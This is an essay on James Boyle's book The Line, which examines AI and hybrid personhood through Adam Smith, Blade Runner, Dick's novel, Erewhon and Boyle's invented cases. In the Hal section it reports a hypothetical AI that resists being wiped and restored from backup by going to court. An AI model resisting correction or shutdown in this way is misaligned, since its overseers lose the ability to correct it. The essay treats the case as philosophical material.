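# James Boyle's use of science fiction as moral argument in The Line

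## Boyle's question about personhood and the part empathy plays in it

In *The Line: AI and the Future of Personhood* (MIT Press, October 2024), James Boyle, a law professor at Duke University, considers how law and morality may come to treat artificial minds and genetically engineered creatures that claim to be persons. Boyle is best known for his work on copyright rather than the philosophy of mind. According to Duke Law School's profile page, *James Boyle*, he founded the Center for the Study of the Public Domain and chaired Creative Commons, the organisation that writes free licences for art and scholarship. Anyone can download the full book from Duke's repository under one of those licences.

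Boyle had already written about personhood in his 2011 essay *Endowed by Their Creator?*, in which an imagined machine goes to court to stop its makers from erasing it. In *The Line*, Boyle (2024) recalls that the law professors and judges who read the essay were polite but sure that its topic was "the purest kind of science fiction".

The book has an introduction, five chapters and a conclusion. In the introduction, Boyle poses his question about personhood and tells the stories of two invented claimants, a computer and a human-animal hybrid. The first chapter, "Slaves, Skin-Jobs and Artificial Sheep", is about empathy. "Skin-job" is the slur for artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*, and the sheep come from the novel it is based on, Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* The second chapter is about whether a machine could be conscious, and the third covers how corporations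 came to hold rights. The fourth covers animals, including Tommy, a chimpanzee whose lawyers sought a writ of habeas corpus, the court order that frees someone from unlawful detention. The fifth is about chimeras, creatures that combine material from more than one species. Most of the fiction is in the introduction and the first chapter, though the second opens with Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*.

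### What the line divides

The line in the title separates persons, "entities with moral and legal rights", from everything that people may buy, sell or destroy. Boyle illustrates it with silly examples in the introduction, which he posted on his website, The Public Domain, in September 2024 as *Read An Excerpt From The Line*. The owner of a chicken may sell it, eat it or dress it in Napoleonic finery. Even a society that banned meat on moral grounds would not give the chicken a vote. If Siri, Apple's digital assistant, begged to stay active on a phone, the owner would laugh. Almost everything people meet in daily life falls so clearly on one side of the line that they seldom notice they are sorting.

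A person in this sense need not be a human being. Corporations own property, sign contracts, sue and hold constitutional rights, which shows that the law can recognize a non-human as a person when it is useful to do so. Boyle also needs the example of slave-holding societies, which treated human beings as property, because it shows that being human has not always been enough to count as a person.

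A species-based view of personhood holds that an entity should qualify by being human, whatever its abilities. This would exclude a thoughtful, self-aware computer solely because of its origin. A capacity-based view instead requires certain mental abilities, such as self-awareness or reasoning, whatever the entity's species or material, which threatens to exclude human beings who lack them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an excerpt from the second chapter, Boyle (2025) raises this second problem against the Turing Test, which a machine passes if an interrogator cannot tell its typed answers from a human being's. Babies and people in comas might fail such a test, but Boyle regards them as persons without question.

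Boyle's own position bases personhood on both species membership and mental capacity. *The Rise of Synthetic Entities*, a chapter-by-chapter review (Lee, 2026), reports that on pages 233 and 234 of the book he counts every human as a person regardless of ability, along with non-humans that have higher mental capacities. Lee objects that this slides back into discrimination by lineage if humans of low intelligence are protected while cleverer hybrids are not. That objection doesn't seem to apply to Boyle, because the second part of his rule would make the cleverer hybrids persons too. An asymmetry does remain, since humans are persons by birth while everyone else has to demonstrate the required capacities. Boyle expects the law to be similarly uneven, taking human consciousness for granted and demanding more proof from artificial claimants.

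The exam is where the trouble starts, since somebody has to judge whether the candidate has a mind.

### Empathy and efficiency

Boyle expects people to argue for AI personhood in two ways, which he calls, "crudely speaking", empathy and efficiency. In the first, people who deal with a machine or a hybrid begin to wonder whether it is conscious and whether they are treating it rightly, then test that reaction against their principles. His example is a chatbot that keeps somebody's grandmother company, with replies that are sometimes funny and sometimes melancholy. He describes this side of the debate as a back-and-forth between empathy and moral reasoning.

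The efficiency argument for AI personhood follows the model of the corporation. Legislators and judges made companies legal persons because trade runs more smoothly when a company can borrow, lend, sue and be sued in its own name, not because they thought companies had souls. An AI might acquire legal personality for the same reason, so that the victim of a self-driving car has someone to sue, or so that a robotic butler can pay the bills. *The Line We Are Compelled to Confront*, Imagining the Digital Future's report of a talk by Boyle, quotes him as saying that corporations hold rights "not because we empathize with them, but because it's convenient." In the same talk he warned that digital entities with the power to sue could become immortal and amoral actors, "Citizens United on steroids", a reference to the 2010 Supreme Court decision that freed corporate spending on elections.

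Boyle thinks both routes to personhood, empathy and convenience, will be in use at once. Science fiction matters chiefly to the first, because someone wondering whether an artificial being can suffer has to imagine what it is like to be that being. A legislature considering whether it would be convenient to let software hold a bank account doesn't need to imagine this, so a novel would be of little help to it.

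### Sympathy as an act of imagination

Boyle takes his account of how such imagining works from Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and moral philosopher. Smith opens *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* with a chapter on sympathy, in which he argues that nobody feels another person's pain directly. Even when a man's own brother is on the rack, he sees and hears only the outward signs of the pain. He has to imagine himself in his brother's place, and what he then feels is a weaker version of what he would feel if he were there. Smith calls this sympathy, though the modern word is empathy. *Indulgent Sympathy and the Impartial Spectator* (Rust, 2015) describes it as an ability to project oneself into the emotions of others or to simulate them, and adds that for Smith sound moral judgement depends on it.

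If Smith is right, our concern for others extends only as far as our imagination, and stories can help extend it. An argument can establish that if a creature suffers, hurting it needs a justification, but it does much less to make anyone feel that a particular creature, with an odd body and an unfamiliar life, might suffer. A story puts the reader in the creature's situation and supplies the detail needed to imagine it. Lee reports that Boyle makes a historical version of this point on pages 36 to 40, claiming that moving narratives, rather than cold argument, widened the circle of persons in the past.

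The historical claim is doubtful when put that strongly. Campaigns against slavery also used petitions, lawsuits and a good deal of theology, and it is hard to say how much of the result was due to feeling. Boyle's method needs only the weaker claim that arguments about a being often go unheard until somebody has imagined that being.

Smith also saw that people can empathize with something that feels nothing. He observed that people pity the dead for lying in a cold grave, though the dead feel no cold, because the living imagine them as conscious and grieve over what they would then feel. Philosophers also criticise empathy on other grounds, and Rust names Paul Bloom and Jesse Prinz among its critics. One familiar criticism is that empathy favours those who are near, attractive or similar to oneself. Smith's remedy was to have an imagined impartial spectator judge whether a feeling fits its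 object. People can correct their pity for the dead because everyone knows the dead feel nothing, but they disagree about whether a new kind of machine feels anything.

### The seal and the chatbot

Empathy can therefore fail in two directions, and Boyle gives an example of each. The first failure leaves a person outside the line. In the 1780s, British campaigners against the slave trade adopted a seal showing a kneeling slave in chains, surrounded by the words "Am I not a man ..." Boyle reads the question as a demand from someone the law classes as a thing. The seal uses Smith's mechanism by leading viewers to imagine the chains and then asking them to justify keeping the man in them. Boyle wonders how people will reply when a computer or a genetic hybrid asks the same question.

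Boyle knows that many readers will find the comparison offensive. Some writers call talk of robot rights a distraction from injustices that human beings suffer now. Others hold that only human interests should count, and that society should judge the extension of personhood to AI solely by its effects on the human species. Boyle answers this second group by replacing "AI" with "slaves" and "the human species" with "the white race", which turns their claim into an argument against emancipation.

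The substitution undermines the reasoning of a group that decides who counts by asking only what it stands to gain, because such a group has given no moral reason for its answer. But the substitution cannot show that a machine has interests to weigh. The enslaved man on the seal had a mind, and his owners had every chance to know it. Whether an AI system has one is disputed, and a moving appeal in good English does not settle the question.

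Boyle's second example is Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI division, who told the *Washington Post* in June 2022 that he believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. His job was to converse with the system to see whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language, but he was impressed by other replies. These included claims that LaMDA used language "with understanding and intelligence", and they cited its "unique interpretations" of things as a sign that it understood them. When Lemoine gave it a Zen koan about a broken mirror, it produced a reading in which the thing that breaks is the self. Google later fired him.

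Boyle thinks Lemoine was "entirely wrong". LaMDA was a large language model, a program that uses billions of pieces of text to predict what comes next. In plenty of that text, people describe their own thoughts and feelings, so a good predictor will produce similar sentences whether or not it has any. Boyle explains the mistake with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. When someone passes in Chinese characters, he matches their shapes to the rules and passes out the characters they specify. To readers outside, the exchange looks like conversation, but the man understands none of it. Boyle finds this "right on point" as a description of LaMDA, whose performance he calls a brilliant imposture.

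Boyle accepts only part of Searle's argument. Searle also held that no programmed machine could ever be conscious, because consciousness is a biological process like digestion, and Boyle suspects that this reasoning is circular. His own verdict on Lemoine applies to a particular kind of system. Asked whether AI will become conscious, Boyle told GeekWire, "The current architecture is 'no,' but in the future, I think 'yes'".

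Lemoine was not a crank, and understanding how a chatbot works gives little protection against seeing it as a person. Boyle quotes another software engineer, with ten years in the field, who had thought Lemoine "completely bonkers" but then fell in love with a chatbot, debated the ethics of its confinement with it, and afterwards described his own brain as "hacked". Fluent language is especially persuasive. Drayson (2025), in a review headed *The Line*, notes that a long intellectual tradition treated complex language as unique to humans, and that this view held until 2022. Now, according to the notes to an interview with Boyle on the podcast Macro N Cheese, "Sentences no longer imply sentience."

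Mistakes of this second kind could do serious harm. Boyle raises the possibility that people might "empathetically enfranchise" AI systems which then destroy the human species. On a smaller scale, a company that profits from its customers' attachment has a strong reason to encourage it, and Lee fears that designers will choose faces and voices because they stir compassion. In Cosmic Log's *Why It'll Get Harder to Draw the Line Between AI and Us* (2024), Boyle predicts a divided market in which some firms will sell AI agents as "loyal cybernetic servants, and nothing else", owed no more thought than a vacuum cleaner.

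Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human thoughts or feelings to something that may have none, and people do it even with things that have no language or face. According to Lee's review, Boyle discusses two cases on pages 33 to 35. One is the owner who talks to a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum. The other is a mine-clearing robot, which The Spectator Australia describes as a centipede-like machine built by a roboticist at Los Alamos National Laboratory to crawl forward until mines had blown off all its legs. Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* reports that each time the robot lost a leg during a test, it readjusted and went on, until it was dragging itself along on the last one. Its builder was delighted, but the army colonel in command could not stand the sight and ordered a halt, calling the test inhumane.

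The colonel's case differs from Lemoine's. He pitied the robot, though nothing in the story suggests that he believed it was in pain. On Lee's reading, Boyle accepts that such feelings may be irrational but still thinks they are useful, as a check on technology that cold efficiency would not provide. He may be right, but the consequences of acting on these feelings vary. An owner loses nothing by being courteous to a Roomba, and Boyle told Cosmic Log that he would be "very nice" to his. But if people stop a mine-clearing robot out of pity and send in soldiers instead, the soldiers could lose their legs.

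The colonel, Lemoine and the viewers of the abolitionists' seal all imagined themselves in another's place, as Smith described, and doing so felt much the same whether or not the other had a mind. Boyle concludes that people must use reason to check their empathy, but he adds that what they have just seen or read can tilt their reasoning towards belief or doubt. That is why he will not leave stories to the literary critics. He expects people to build their ideas of personhood partly from such "cultural materials." On the book's web page, he promises to treat films, novels and the quarrels over corporate personality "as seriously as I do the abstract philosophy of personhood."

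## The empathy test in Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep? and Blade Runner

Boyle's chapter on empathy draws on two versions of one story. Dick published *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* in 1968, and the director Ridley Scott filmed it as *Blade Runner* in 1982. In both, companies build artificial humans, called androids in the novel and replicants in the film, to labour in space colonies. Some escape to Earth, where Rick Deckard makes his living by finding and killing them. They have flesh and blood and look like everyone else, so Deckard needs the Voight-Kampff test (spelled "Voigt-Kampff" in the novel) to pick them out.

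### Tortoises, butterflies and a calfskin wallet

The examiner shines a thin beam of light into the suspect's eye and describes short scenes, many involving harm to an animal. Instruments record reactions the suspect cannot control, such as a blush or a tightening of the eye muscles. The examiner gives more weight to the speed and strength of these reactions than to the suspect's answers.

At the start of the film, an examiner tells a suspect to imagine that he has flipped a tortoise onto its back in the desert, then asks why he isn't helping it as it bakes in the sun. Later Deckard tests Rachael, who lives at the headquarters of the company that makes the replicants. He tells her that someone has given her a calfskin wallet for her birthday, and she replies that she would report the giver to the police. He then describes a small son who shows her his butterfly collection and killing jar,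 and she says she would take the boy to the doctor. Dick wrote both of the questions Deckard asks Rachael, while the tortoise question is new to the film.

Dick also explains the concern about animals. A nuclear war has killed most of them, the survivors are very expensive, and looking after one is a mark of decency. Deckard cannot afford a real sheep, so he keeps an electric one on his roof and hides the fact from his neighbours. Scott leaves out most of this background, so his viewers, many of whom must have owned leather wallets, hear the question about the wallet without learning why anyone would find it shocking.

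In his interview with Macro N Cheese, Boyle explained what he finds ironic about the test. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The police judge artificial humans by how much they empathize with animals, which are not human either.
2. If a suspect shows less empathy than the police think proper, they conclude that they need feel none for the suspect.
3. They then kill the suspect.
4. So the police treat one kind of non-human with the very indifference they condemn when a suspect shows it towards another kind, and by their own standard they fail.

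Boyle asked, "It's a test of empathy, but whose empathy?" and answered that it seems to be ours. He thinks the test really measures how far humans can shrink their moral circle by declaring someone weird and then feeling free to ignore what happens to them. The general lesson is that people who set a test for others should ask whether they could pass it themselves. *This Future Looks Familiar* (2017), an essay on the science fiction site Tor.com, reads the story similarly, describing the test as "not about having enough empathy, but about having empathy for the correct things."

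The argument has a gap, however. Feeling nothing for a suspect is a failing only if the suspect can be hurt. A tortoise on its back is very probably in distress. If an android is just an elaborate puppet, then an examiner who cares about the tortoise and not about the android has made no mistake, and Boyle would have to agree, since he thinks Lemoine was wrong to see a mind in LaMDA. The reversal therefore cannot establish that artificial humans are persons. It does show that the police measure whether a suspect feels for others without trying to find out whether the suspect can suffer.

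### The humans who might fail and the human who passed

The police could reply that Boyle has mistaken a way of identifying androids for a moral judgment about them. They would say that they kill androids for being androids, and that the questions about animals are only a quick way to identify them. Dick gives this reply some support, because after a killing the police can confirm the result by analysing the corpse's bone marrow, which has nothing to do with empathy.

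Early in the novel, Deckard's superior tells him that a group of psychiatrists in Leningrad are worried about the test. They believe a few mental patients with flattened emotional reactions would fail it although they are human. The police would take them for androids and shoot them. Everyone in the conversation assumes that this would be a terrible mistake. But it wouldn't be a mistake if a lack of empathy were enough to justify killing, so suspects are ultimately condemned for having been made in a factory.

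The android manufacturer exploits this weakness. When Rachael fails, the head of the company insists that she is human and never learned to react normally because she grew up on a spaceship with only a few adults. Deckard nearly believes him. Then, as one more test, he remarks that his briefcase is genuine human babyhide. The needles jump a moment too late, and he knows that Rachael is an android.

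To the people in the novel, empathy is more than a marker like a serial number. Galvan argues in *Entering the Posthuman Collective* that the belief in a uniquely human empathy also protects the human community from outsiders. By this reasoning, if only humans can empathize, only relationships with other humans are worth having, and an android has no claim to join any group. Deckard likes to think of androids as solitary predators because it makes his job easier to bear. The police use the test to detect androids and its result to excuse killing them, and Boyle's second premise fairly describes that excuse.

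Dick's other hard case is a human who passes the test. Deckard meets the bounty hunter Phil Resch at a police station on Mission Street that he never knew existed, where the man in charge turns out to be an android. Resch is so cold-blooded that Deckard begins to suspect he is an android too. Resch adores his pet squirrel, but he shoots Luba Luft, an android who sings Mozart at the opera, and seems to enjoy killing her. Deckard tests him, half hoping that he will fail, and Resch turns out to be human. Panka's *Policing the Boundaries* connects this episode with the problems of using the test to sort people into classes.

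Deckard then tests himself with the apparatus. He imagines killing a female android and sees the needle move. He tells Resch that the test does not cover a defect in his empathy, his feelings about androids. Resch replies that humans would have no defence if they empathized with androids as they do with animals.

Deckard, who administers the test for a living, works out Boyle's reversal within the novel. Dick also gives the other side its best line in Resch's reply, which has some merit because the androids Deckard is hunting have killed people to get to Earth.

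### What Dick's androids lack

A literary critic might object that Boyle makes the test look more arbitrary than it is. The androids in Dick's novel do lack empathy, as one scene shows. John Isidore, a lonely man whom radiation has left slow-witted, is sheltering three androids when he finds a live spider, which is precious because so few animals are left. The android Pris wonders whether it needs all eight legs. She snips off four with scissors, and her companion Roy Baty holds a match to the spider to make it walk. Isidore cannot bear it and drowns the spider in the sink.

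Christ and Pop Culture's *Do Humans Dream of Empathic Robots?* quotes another android, Garland, who runs the Mission Street station and openly admits to Deckard that "we lack a specific talent you humans possess."

Dick was writing mainly about people. In "The Android and the Human", a speech he gave in Vancouver in 1972, he used the word "android" for people who have let others turn them into instruments and have become obedient and predictable. He also traced the idea to his research for an earlier novel, when he read the diary of an SS man in Poland who complained that the cries of starving children kept him awake. For Dick, an android was a metaphor for somebody with a human body and something missing inside it. Peter Fitting, a critic who compares the novel with the film, writes that Dick's androids are "not so much not-human as inhuman". Fitting also thinks Dick has to strike a careful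 balance, because he wants some sympathy for the androids as an exploited class but also uses them to warn about what people might become.

If the androids represent the SS man, then it is a serious misreading to see the novel as a plea for misunderstood machines. The empathy test would be detecting something real and worth fearing.

In Scott's film, by contrast, the replicants grieve for one another, and at the end their leader, Roy Batty, pulls Deckard to safety although Deckard has been trying to kill him. A police captain explains early on that the makers expected replicants to develop emotions after a few years, and gave them a lifespan of only four years to prevent it. On that account, the test detects youth as much as anything else. The Paris Review's *Life After Empathy* (2017) concludes, "Empathy can't make human life sacred if replicants feel it, too."

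Scott also drops Mercerism, the religion that most of Dick's humans share. Believers grip the handles of an "empathy box" and merge with one another and with Wilbur Mercer, an old man climbing a hill while unseen enemies throw stones at him. Androids cannot take part, so in the novel their lack of empathy shuts them out of an experience that ordinary people have every day. In the film, the claim that replicants lack empathy comes mostly from the police.

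Boyle does not distinguish sharply between the novel and the film, at least when he talks about them. He said on the podcast Macro N Cheese that Dick "sets up" the irony of the test and that *Blade Runner* continues it, then gave the result as the message he takes from the movie. This combines two different arguments, because the police are wrong about the replicants in the film but largely right about the androids in the novel, where the question is whether being right excuses them.

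Failing the empathy test does not fully settle whether a being deserves empathy, because a being that cannot feel for others may still have feelings of its own. Luba Luft is frightened before Resch shoots her, and Roy Baty cries out in anguish when Deckard kills his wife. Strange Horizons asks of the novel, "Do those who can't show empathy still deserve it?" Dick's humans already treat animals as if they do. Deckard reflects that empathy seems to exist only among human beings, which means that the spider and the tortoise have none. They would fail the test as surely as any android, yet people revere them.

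Resch's remaining argument is that androids are dangerous. Someone who is clever and strong and feels nothing for others is a threat in a way that a spider isn't, and Mercer himself permits his followers to kill killers. Boyle told Macro N Cheese that people already make moral decisions badly, and do worse when someone has told them to be afraid. That's true, but people are sometimes right to be afraid, and the reversal doesn't help us decide when. A real threat may justify stopping the android, but it doesn't justify enjoying the killing, as Resch does, or concluding that nothing of value has died.

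So Boyle's argument survives the objection, but only as a criticism of the people who give the test. Dick would probably have preferred it that way, since he worried that Deckard's work would make him as cold as the androids he hunts. The novel's version is also more useful for Boyle's larger purpose. Deciding how to treat an artificial mind that could suffer but cared nothing for anyone is much harder than deciding how to treat a replicant who turns out to be kind, and the first artificial mind to claim personhood may not be likeable.

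### The moral stroboscope

Scott wins viewers' sympathy for the replicants more through images than argument, and Boyle takes a second idea from this technique. A stroboscope is a lamp that flashes so fast that a moving object seems to freeze or jump. Boyle calls *Blade Runner* a "moral stroboscope" because it switches rapidly between images of the same being, and the viewer's moral reaction jumps with them. Psychologists call this mechanism priming, in which an image or idea shown first changes the reaction to whatever follows.

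Boyle's list of images includes a beautiful woman, a frightened child, an animal reunited with its mate, a ballerina and a killing machine. He did not name the replicant in the interview, but the list fits Pris, whom the police file describes as a "basic pleasure model". Her scenes with the toymaker J.F. Sebastian, in and around his apartment, show how the switching works:

- She first appears to him as a lost child, huddled in rubbish outside his building, hungry and saying that she is an orphan.
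- When Roy arrives she is a lover. They kiss, and he tells her that the two of them are the only ones left.
- Sebastian asks them to show him something. Pris turns a graceful cartwheel, like a dancer, and then picks an egg out of boiling water with her bare hand.
- Deckard comes in with a gun and finds her sitting among the toys, as still as a doll. She kicks him across the room and clamps his head between her thighs, and now she is a killing machine.
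- He shoots her, and she thrashes on the floor, screaming.

A viewer's feelings about Pris can go from protectiveness to desire to terror to pity within a few scenes, though she has not changed. Boyle thinks this effect is deliberate and meant to bring on "a kind of moral seizure", after which viewers ask themselves whether their intuitions are really so easy to manipulate.

The philosophical essay *Picturing the Human (Body and Soul)* gives the last of these moments more authority than Boyle does. It argues that viewers respond to the violence instinctively, seeing the replicants' behaviour as an expression of pain and not as "an empty mechanical analogue" of it. By the time Deckard fires again to stop Pris's limbs from thrashing, viewers don't need dialogue to tell them that he is killing someone. If that is right, one of the flashes shows Pris as she is, and viewers who pity her have learned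 something about her.

Pris's pain looks human because the viewer is watching a human being, Daryl Hannah. The conference paper *When A Man Loves a Robot* treats the film as a warning against assuming that "the representation of humans on film is a neutral process". Scott could have made Pris a metal box with a speaker and kept the plot. She would have had the same inner life, or the same lack of one, but far fewer viewers would have minded when Deckard shot her.

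None of this settles whether the pity is correct. Suppose a judge discovers that she gives lighter sentences to defendants in good suits. She should look for evidence that has nothing to do with the suit, not conclude that sentencing is meaningless or that well-dressed defendants are always guilty. Since Pris is the same being throughout, a difference in reaction that comes only from lighting, costume or camera angle cannot reveal anything about her. But the viewer also sees Pris make plans to stay alive and cling to Roy. Those facts are evidence of another kind, and the stroboscope gives no reason to discard them.

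### Empathy made to order

Lee accepts the stroboscope as a description of how people react but uses it to challenge Boyle's hopes for empathy. If priming can produce empathy, a company can use it to make the public pity a well-designed robot, and that pity would then become a case for granting the product legal rights. Lee calls this "moral hijacking" and contrasts it with the campaigns in which empathy helped extend rights to human beings. He wants institutions to guard against it and people to ask whether anything about the machine justifies their empathy, not just whether they feel it.

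Boyle had already conceded much of this. In the introduction on The Public Domain, he worries that a burst of sympathy could take people "in exactly the wrong direction", towards a clever chatbot or a mouse with a lot of human DNA. He wants reason to check empathy, and in the interview, after bringing up the stroboscope, he asks how viewers can pull back and work out the right response. Lee's objection would defeat an argument that treated sympathy as proof of personhood, but Boyle treats sympathy as a reason to start asking whether something is a person.

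Asking may still not achieve much. People could test their pity by changing a machine's appearance and voice while keeping the system the same. If they stop pitying it once it loses its face and trembling voice, the design caused the pity. If the pity remains, they have to look at how the system operates, as Boyle did with LaMDA. This is a sensible procedure for a judge or a philosopher, but someone who has lived with a charming device for three years is less likely to try it, and companies will be selling to that person. Lee seems right here that individual reflection needs some institutional support.

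His account of the motive is less convincing. A company that won full personhood for its product would lose the product, because nobody can own or sell a person. It would do better to encourage people's attachment to the product while continuing to own it. Lee's own review contains a more plausible motive. A firm might want its AI to have just enough legal personality to take the blame when something goes wrong. But that firm would probably argue from convenience, as the advocates of corporate personality did, and would not need anyone to feel sympathy for the machine.

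Dick had already imagined a company that creates sympathy for its products to protect them. Late in the novel, Rachael sleeps with Deckard, then tells him that her makers want to stop the bounty hunters and have found that men who sleep with her can no longer bring themselves to kill androids. The only exception before Deckard, she says, was Phil Resch. The plan fails with Deckard too. He is miserable about it, but that same night he kills the last three androids on his list, including Pris, who in the novel is the same model as Rachael and has her face.

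## Makers and their creatures: Erewhon, Frankenstein and Boyle's own stories

Boyle opens his chapter on artificial intelligence with a passage from Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel published nearly a century before Dick wrote about androids. The title, roughly "nowhere" spelled backwards, is also the name of the imaginary country where the novel is set. The Erewhonians jail people for falling ill and treat embezzlement as an illness. Centuries before the narrator arrives, a professor persuaded them that machines were evolving and would one day supplant the human race, so they destroyed every machine that had been in use for less than 271 years.

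### Butler's evolving machines

The professor begins with the young earth, a hot ball with nothing alive on it. An observer at that time would have wrongly thought that nothing conscious could develop there. Machines may have little consciousness now, he says, but molluscs don't have much either, and machines have changed more in a thousand years than animals have in millions. He concludes that it would be safer to "nip the mischief in the bud".

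Butler was joking, though readers disagree about his target. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* thirteen years earlier, and some think Butler stretched its reasoning to machines to make it look absurd. Others think he was mocking the people who wanted to suppress it. Boyle thinks the argument has force whichever Butler meant. If human consciousness comes from physical processes in the brain, anyone who denies that a machine could ever be conscious has to explain why physical processes in other materials could never produce it.

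Boyle also likes how Butler blurs familiar boundaries. In *Erewhon*, a hen's eggshell is as much a device for holding an egg as an egg-cup is, and a potato in a dark cellar shows "low cunning" in sending its shoots towards the window. The most complex machines Butler knew were things like steam engines and industrial looms, and machines have advanced so far and so quickly since then that Boyle distrusts confident forecasts in either direction.

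Butler's argument works well against ruling out machine consciousness merely because a machine is a machine, but it gives no reason to think that any particular machine is conscious. The potato shows how easily the reasoning can go too far. Its shoots bend towards light because a hormone makes the cells on their shaded side grow longer, which requires no cunning. Boyle remarks that the critics of evolution turned out to be wrong, and he expects denials of machine consciousness to follow theirs closely. But fossils and comparative anatomy showed that those critics were wrong, and nobody has comparable evidence for conscious machines.

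### Hal goes to court

In the 2011 essay, Boyle imagines Hal, an artificial mind made of neural networks that evolve by competing with one another. The programmers want a machine that can pass for human in conversation, so they give the successful networks more computing power and let them replicate with random variations. After many generations, Hal wins the Loebner Prize, a real contest for such programs, by complaining about its boss, flirting and composing bad poetry on demand.

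Then Hal stops talking to its programmers. In a manifesto, it calls its imitation of a human being "one huge fake", about as authentic as a human pretending to be a mollusc. It says that human beings are boring and that it would rather look for new ways of factoring polynomials. It tells the FBI that its makers have kidnapped it, and it petitions for habeas corpus under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, and the Fourteenth, which promises every person the equal protection of the laws. It wants a court to stop the programmers from wiping it and restarting from an earlier, more manageable backup. It also wants the prize money held in trust, because the contest rules anticipate that a winning program might one day be able to own its winnings.

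Boyle thinks Hal's case is stronger because Hal rejected the test it had passed and because its code had evolved. Searle's Chinese Room leads people to suspect that programmers have written a clever imitation, but nobody designed Hal to stop imitating. This supports Hal's case less than it seems to, because the process that shaped Hal rewarded convincing talk, so its manifesto is open to the same doubt as LaMDA's claims about itself.

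Hal returns in *The Line*, more polite than before. In the passage Boyle quotes in *Q&A with James Boyle* (Kalb, 2024), the machine goes silent, then announces that it has become fully conscious and thanks its programmers for their hard work. It sends "lengthy, eloquent letters" to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and goes to court, citing the same two amendments.

### The Chimpy and its maker

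The Chimpy, the other candidate for personhood in Boyle's book, does not claim to be a person. It belongs to a species engineered from chimpanzee and human DNA and is fluent in sign language. Its makers advertise it as biddable, tractable and "guaranteed not to form unions". When Boyle described the Chimpy to Kalb, he gave its IQ as 65. A human being with that score is without question a person, so low intelligence alone cannot justify owning a Chimpy.

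Dr F.N. Stein, the inventor of the Chimpys, appears on television with a group of them, who have orders to "eat bananas, scratch and look cute". Critics have accused him of violating the Declaration of Independence, which says that all men are "endowed by their Creator with certain unalienable Rights". Stein is usually full of bluster, but he quietly agrees that the words are true of human beings. He then assures everyone that, as the Chimpys' creator, "I gave them no such rights."

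Stein's reply assumes, without saying so, that a being has only the rights its maker chose to give it. Suppose a laboratory assembled a complete human genome from chemicals and grew a healthy baby from it. On Stein's premise, the scientists could keep the baby as property as long as they gave it no rights. Almost nobody would accept that. Stein could object that the baby is human and the Chimpys are not, but then his argument would rest on species, and it would no longer matter who made them.

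John Locke answered an older form of this argument in the seventeenth century. Robert Filmer had defended the absolute power of kings by comparing it to a father's power over the children he begets. Locke replied that a father doesn't really make his child, since he has no idea how its body works, and that the true maker is God. That reply might help Stein, because he does know how he made the Chimpys, or at least holds the designs. A better reply is that making a creature, even knowing how it works, doesn't give the maker authority over its moral status or permission to make it suffer.

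Stein's argument is stronger if he means legal rights, which depend on what lawmakers have granted. Boyle imagines constitutional lawyers giving Hal much the same answer, that humans wrote the Constitution and can decide whom it protects. This answer would describe the law accurately, as it would have under slavery, but it would not show that the law was just.

The inventor's name, a pun on *Frankenstein*, is the clearest reference to Mary Shelley's novel in Boyle's cases. The 2011 essay mentions *Frankenstein* only once, in a remark about creations that turn on their creators, "from Frankenstein to Skynet", the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Boyle offers no reading of the novel there comparable to his reading of *Blade Runner*.

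That's a pity, because Shelley wrote the best answer to Stein. When the creature confronts Victor Frankenstein in the Alps, he says he ought to have been Victor's Adam and asks to be heard. Victor hates him, but for the first time he feels that having made the creature gives him duties he wouldn't have to a stranger, which is the opposite of Stein's conclusion. Shelley also tried something like the Turing Test. The creature visits a blind old man, who listens to him kindly until the man's family come home, see the creature and drive him out.

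### Spock, Data and a doll with no brain

Stein's fallback is the species-based view that only human beings can have rights. Boyle tests it with two *Star Trek* characters, the half-Vulcan Mr Spock and the android Mr Data. In the interview with Kalb, he asked whether, if the two turned up, people would send them to the mines because they are not human.

A rule about all possible persons fails if even one exception is possible, so it doesn't matter that Spock and Data are fictional. Spock is the stronger counterexample. Nobody who accepts that Vulcans exist doubts that they feel pain, and anyone who thinks Spock's human mother makes the difference can use his Vulcan father instead. Data is a harder case, because people would argue about whether a real android felt pain. In "The Measure of a Man" (1989), Data is put on trial when a scientist who wants to dismantle him argues that he is Starfleet's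 property. The judge says she doesn't know whether Data has a soul, and rules that he is free to choose.

In 2011 Boyle paired Hal with a different creature, a sex doll called Vanna that Dr Stein has grown from human and roundworm DNA. She looks like a woman in her twenties but has no brainstem and, according to Stein, no mental states "unless wriggling when you touch her counts". The US Patent and Trademark Office had announced in 1987 that it would not grant patents over human beings, so Stein's lawyers describe her as non-human. They point out that her genome overlaps with a human one by only 70 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a pumpkin's. In Boyle's story the Moral Majority and the Nevada Sex Workers Association both want the authorities to intervene, while the biotechnology industry defends the patent.

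Boyle uses the pumpkin to show why a percentage of shared DNA cannot settle who is human, since a small genetic difference can greatly change how a creature develops. He also suggests that a legislature could ban Vannas because of what making them would do to everyone else, without calling them persons.

| Invented being | Body | Mind | What the reader has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal | Computer hardware | Claims full consciousness | Whether a mind needs a human body to count |
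| Vanna | Looks human | None | Whether looking human counts by itself |
| The Chimpy | Part chimpanzee, part human | Signs fluently, with limited intelligence | How much humanity is enough, and of what kind |

Hal and Vanna make a clear contrast because each has what the other lacks. A reader who would free Hal but feels no duty to Vanna evidently cares about minds. The Chimpy is a less clear case, because a reader who wants to free it might be responding to its signing, its human DNA, its obedience or the nasty advertisement. Lee reports that Boyle lists five possible criteria for the humanity of hybrids on pages 198 to 202 of the book: percentage, provenance, procreation, portrayal and potential. According to Lee, Boyle observes that ethicists concentrate on intellectual potential, while the public reacts more to a creature's appearance and where its material came from. The Chimpy combines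 several of these criteria, as a real hybrid would, which makes it harder to tell which of them moves the reader.

### Taking down the scaffolding

Boyle calls the sympathy that a story builds "empathetic scaffolding". Nobody has met a Chimpy, so readers have no settled feelings about one to reason from until the story supplies some. Builders remove scaffolding once a wall can stand without it, so if the comparison holds, readers should keep their judgment about the Chimpys after they stop picturing them in the television studio.

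In the book's conclusion, Boyle asks readers to imagine that a discussion of fetal personhood had come before the question about the Chimpy, and to see whether their answer changes.

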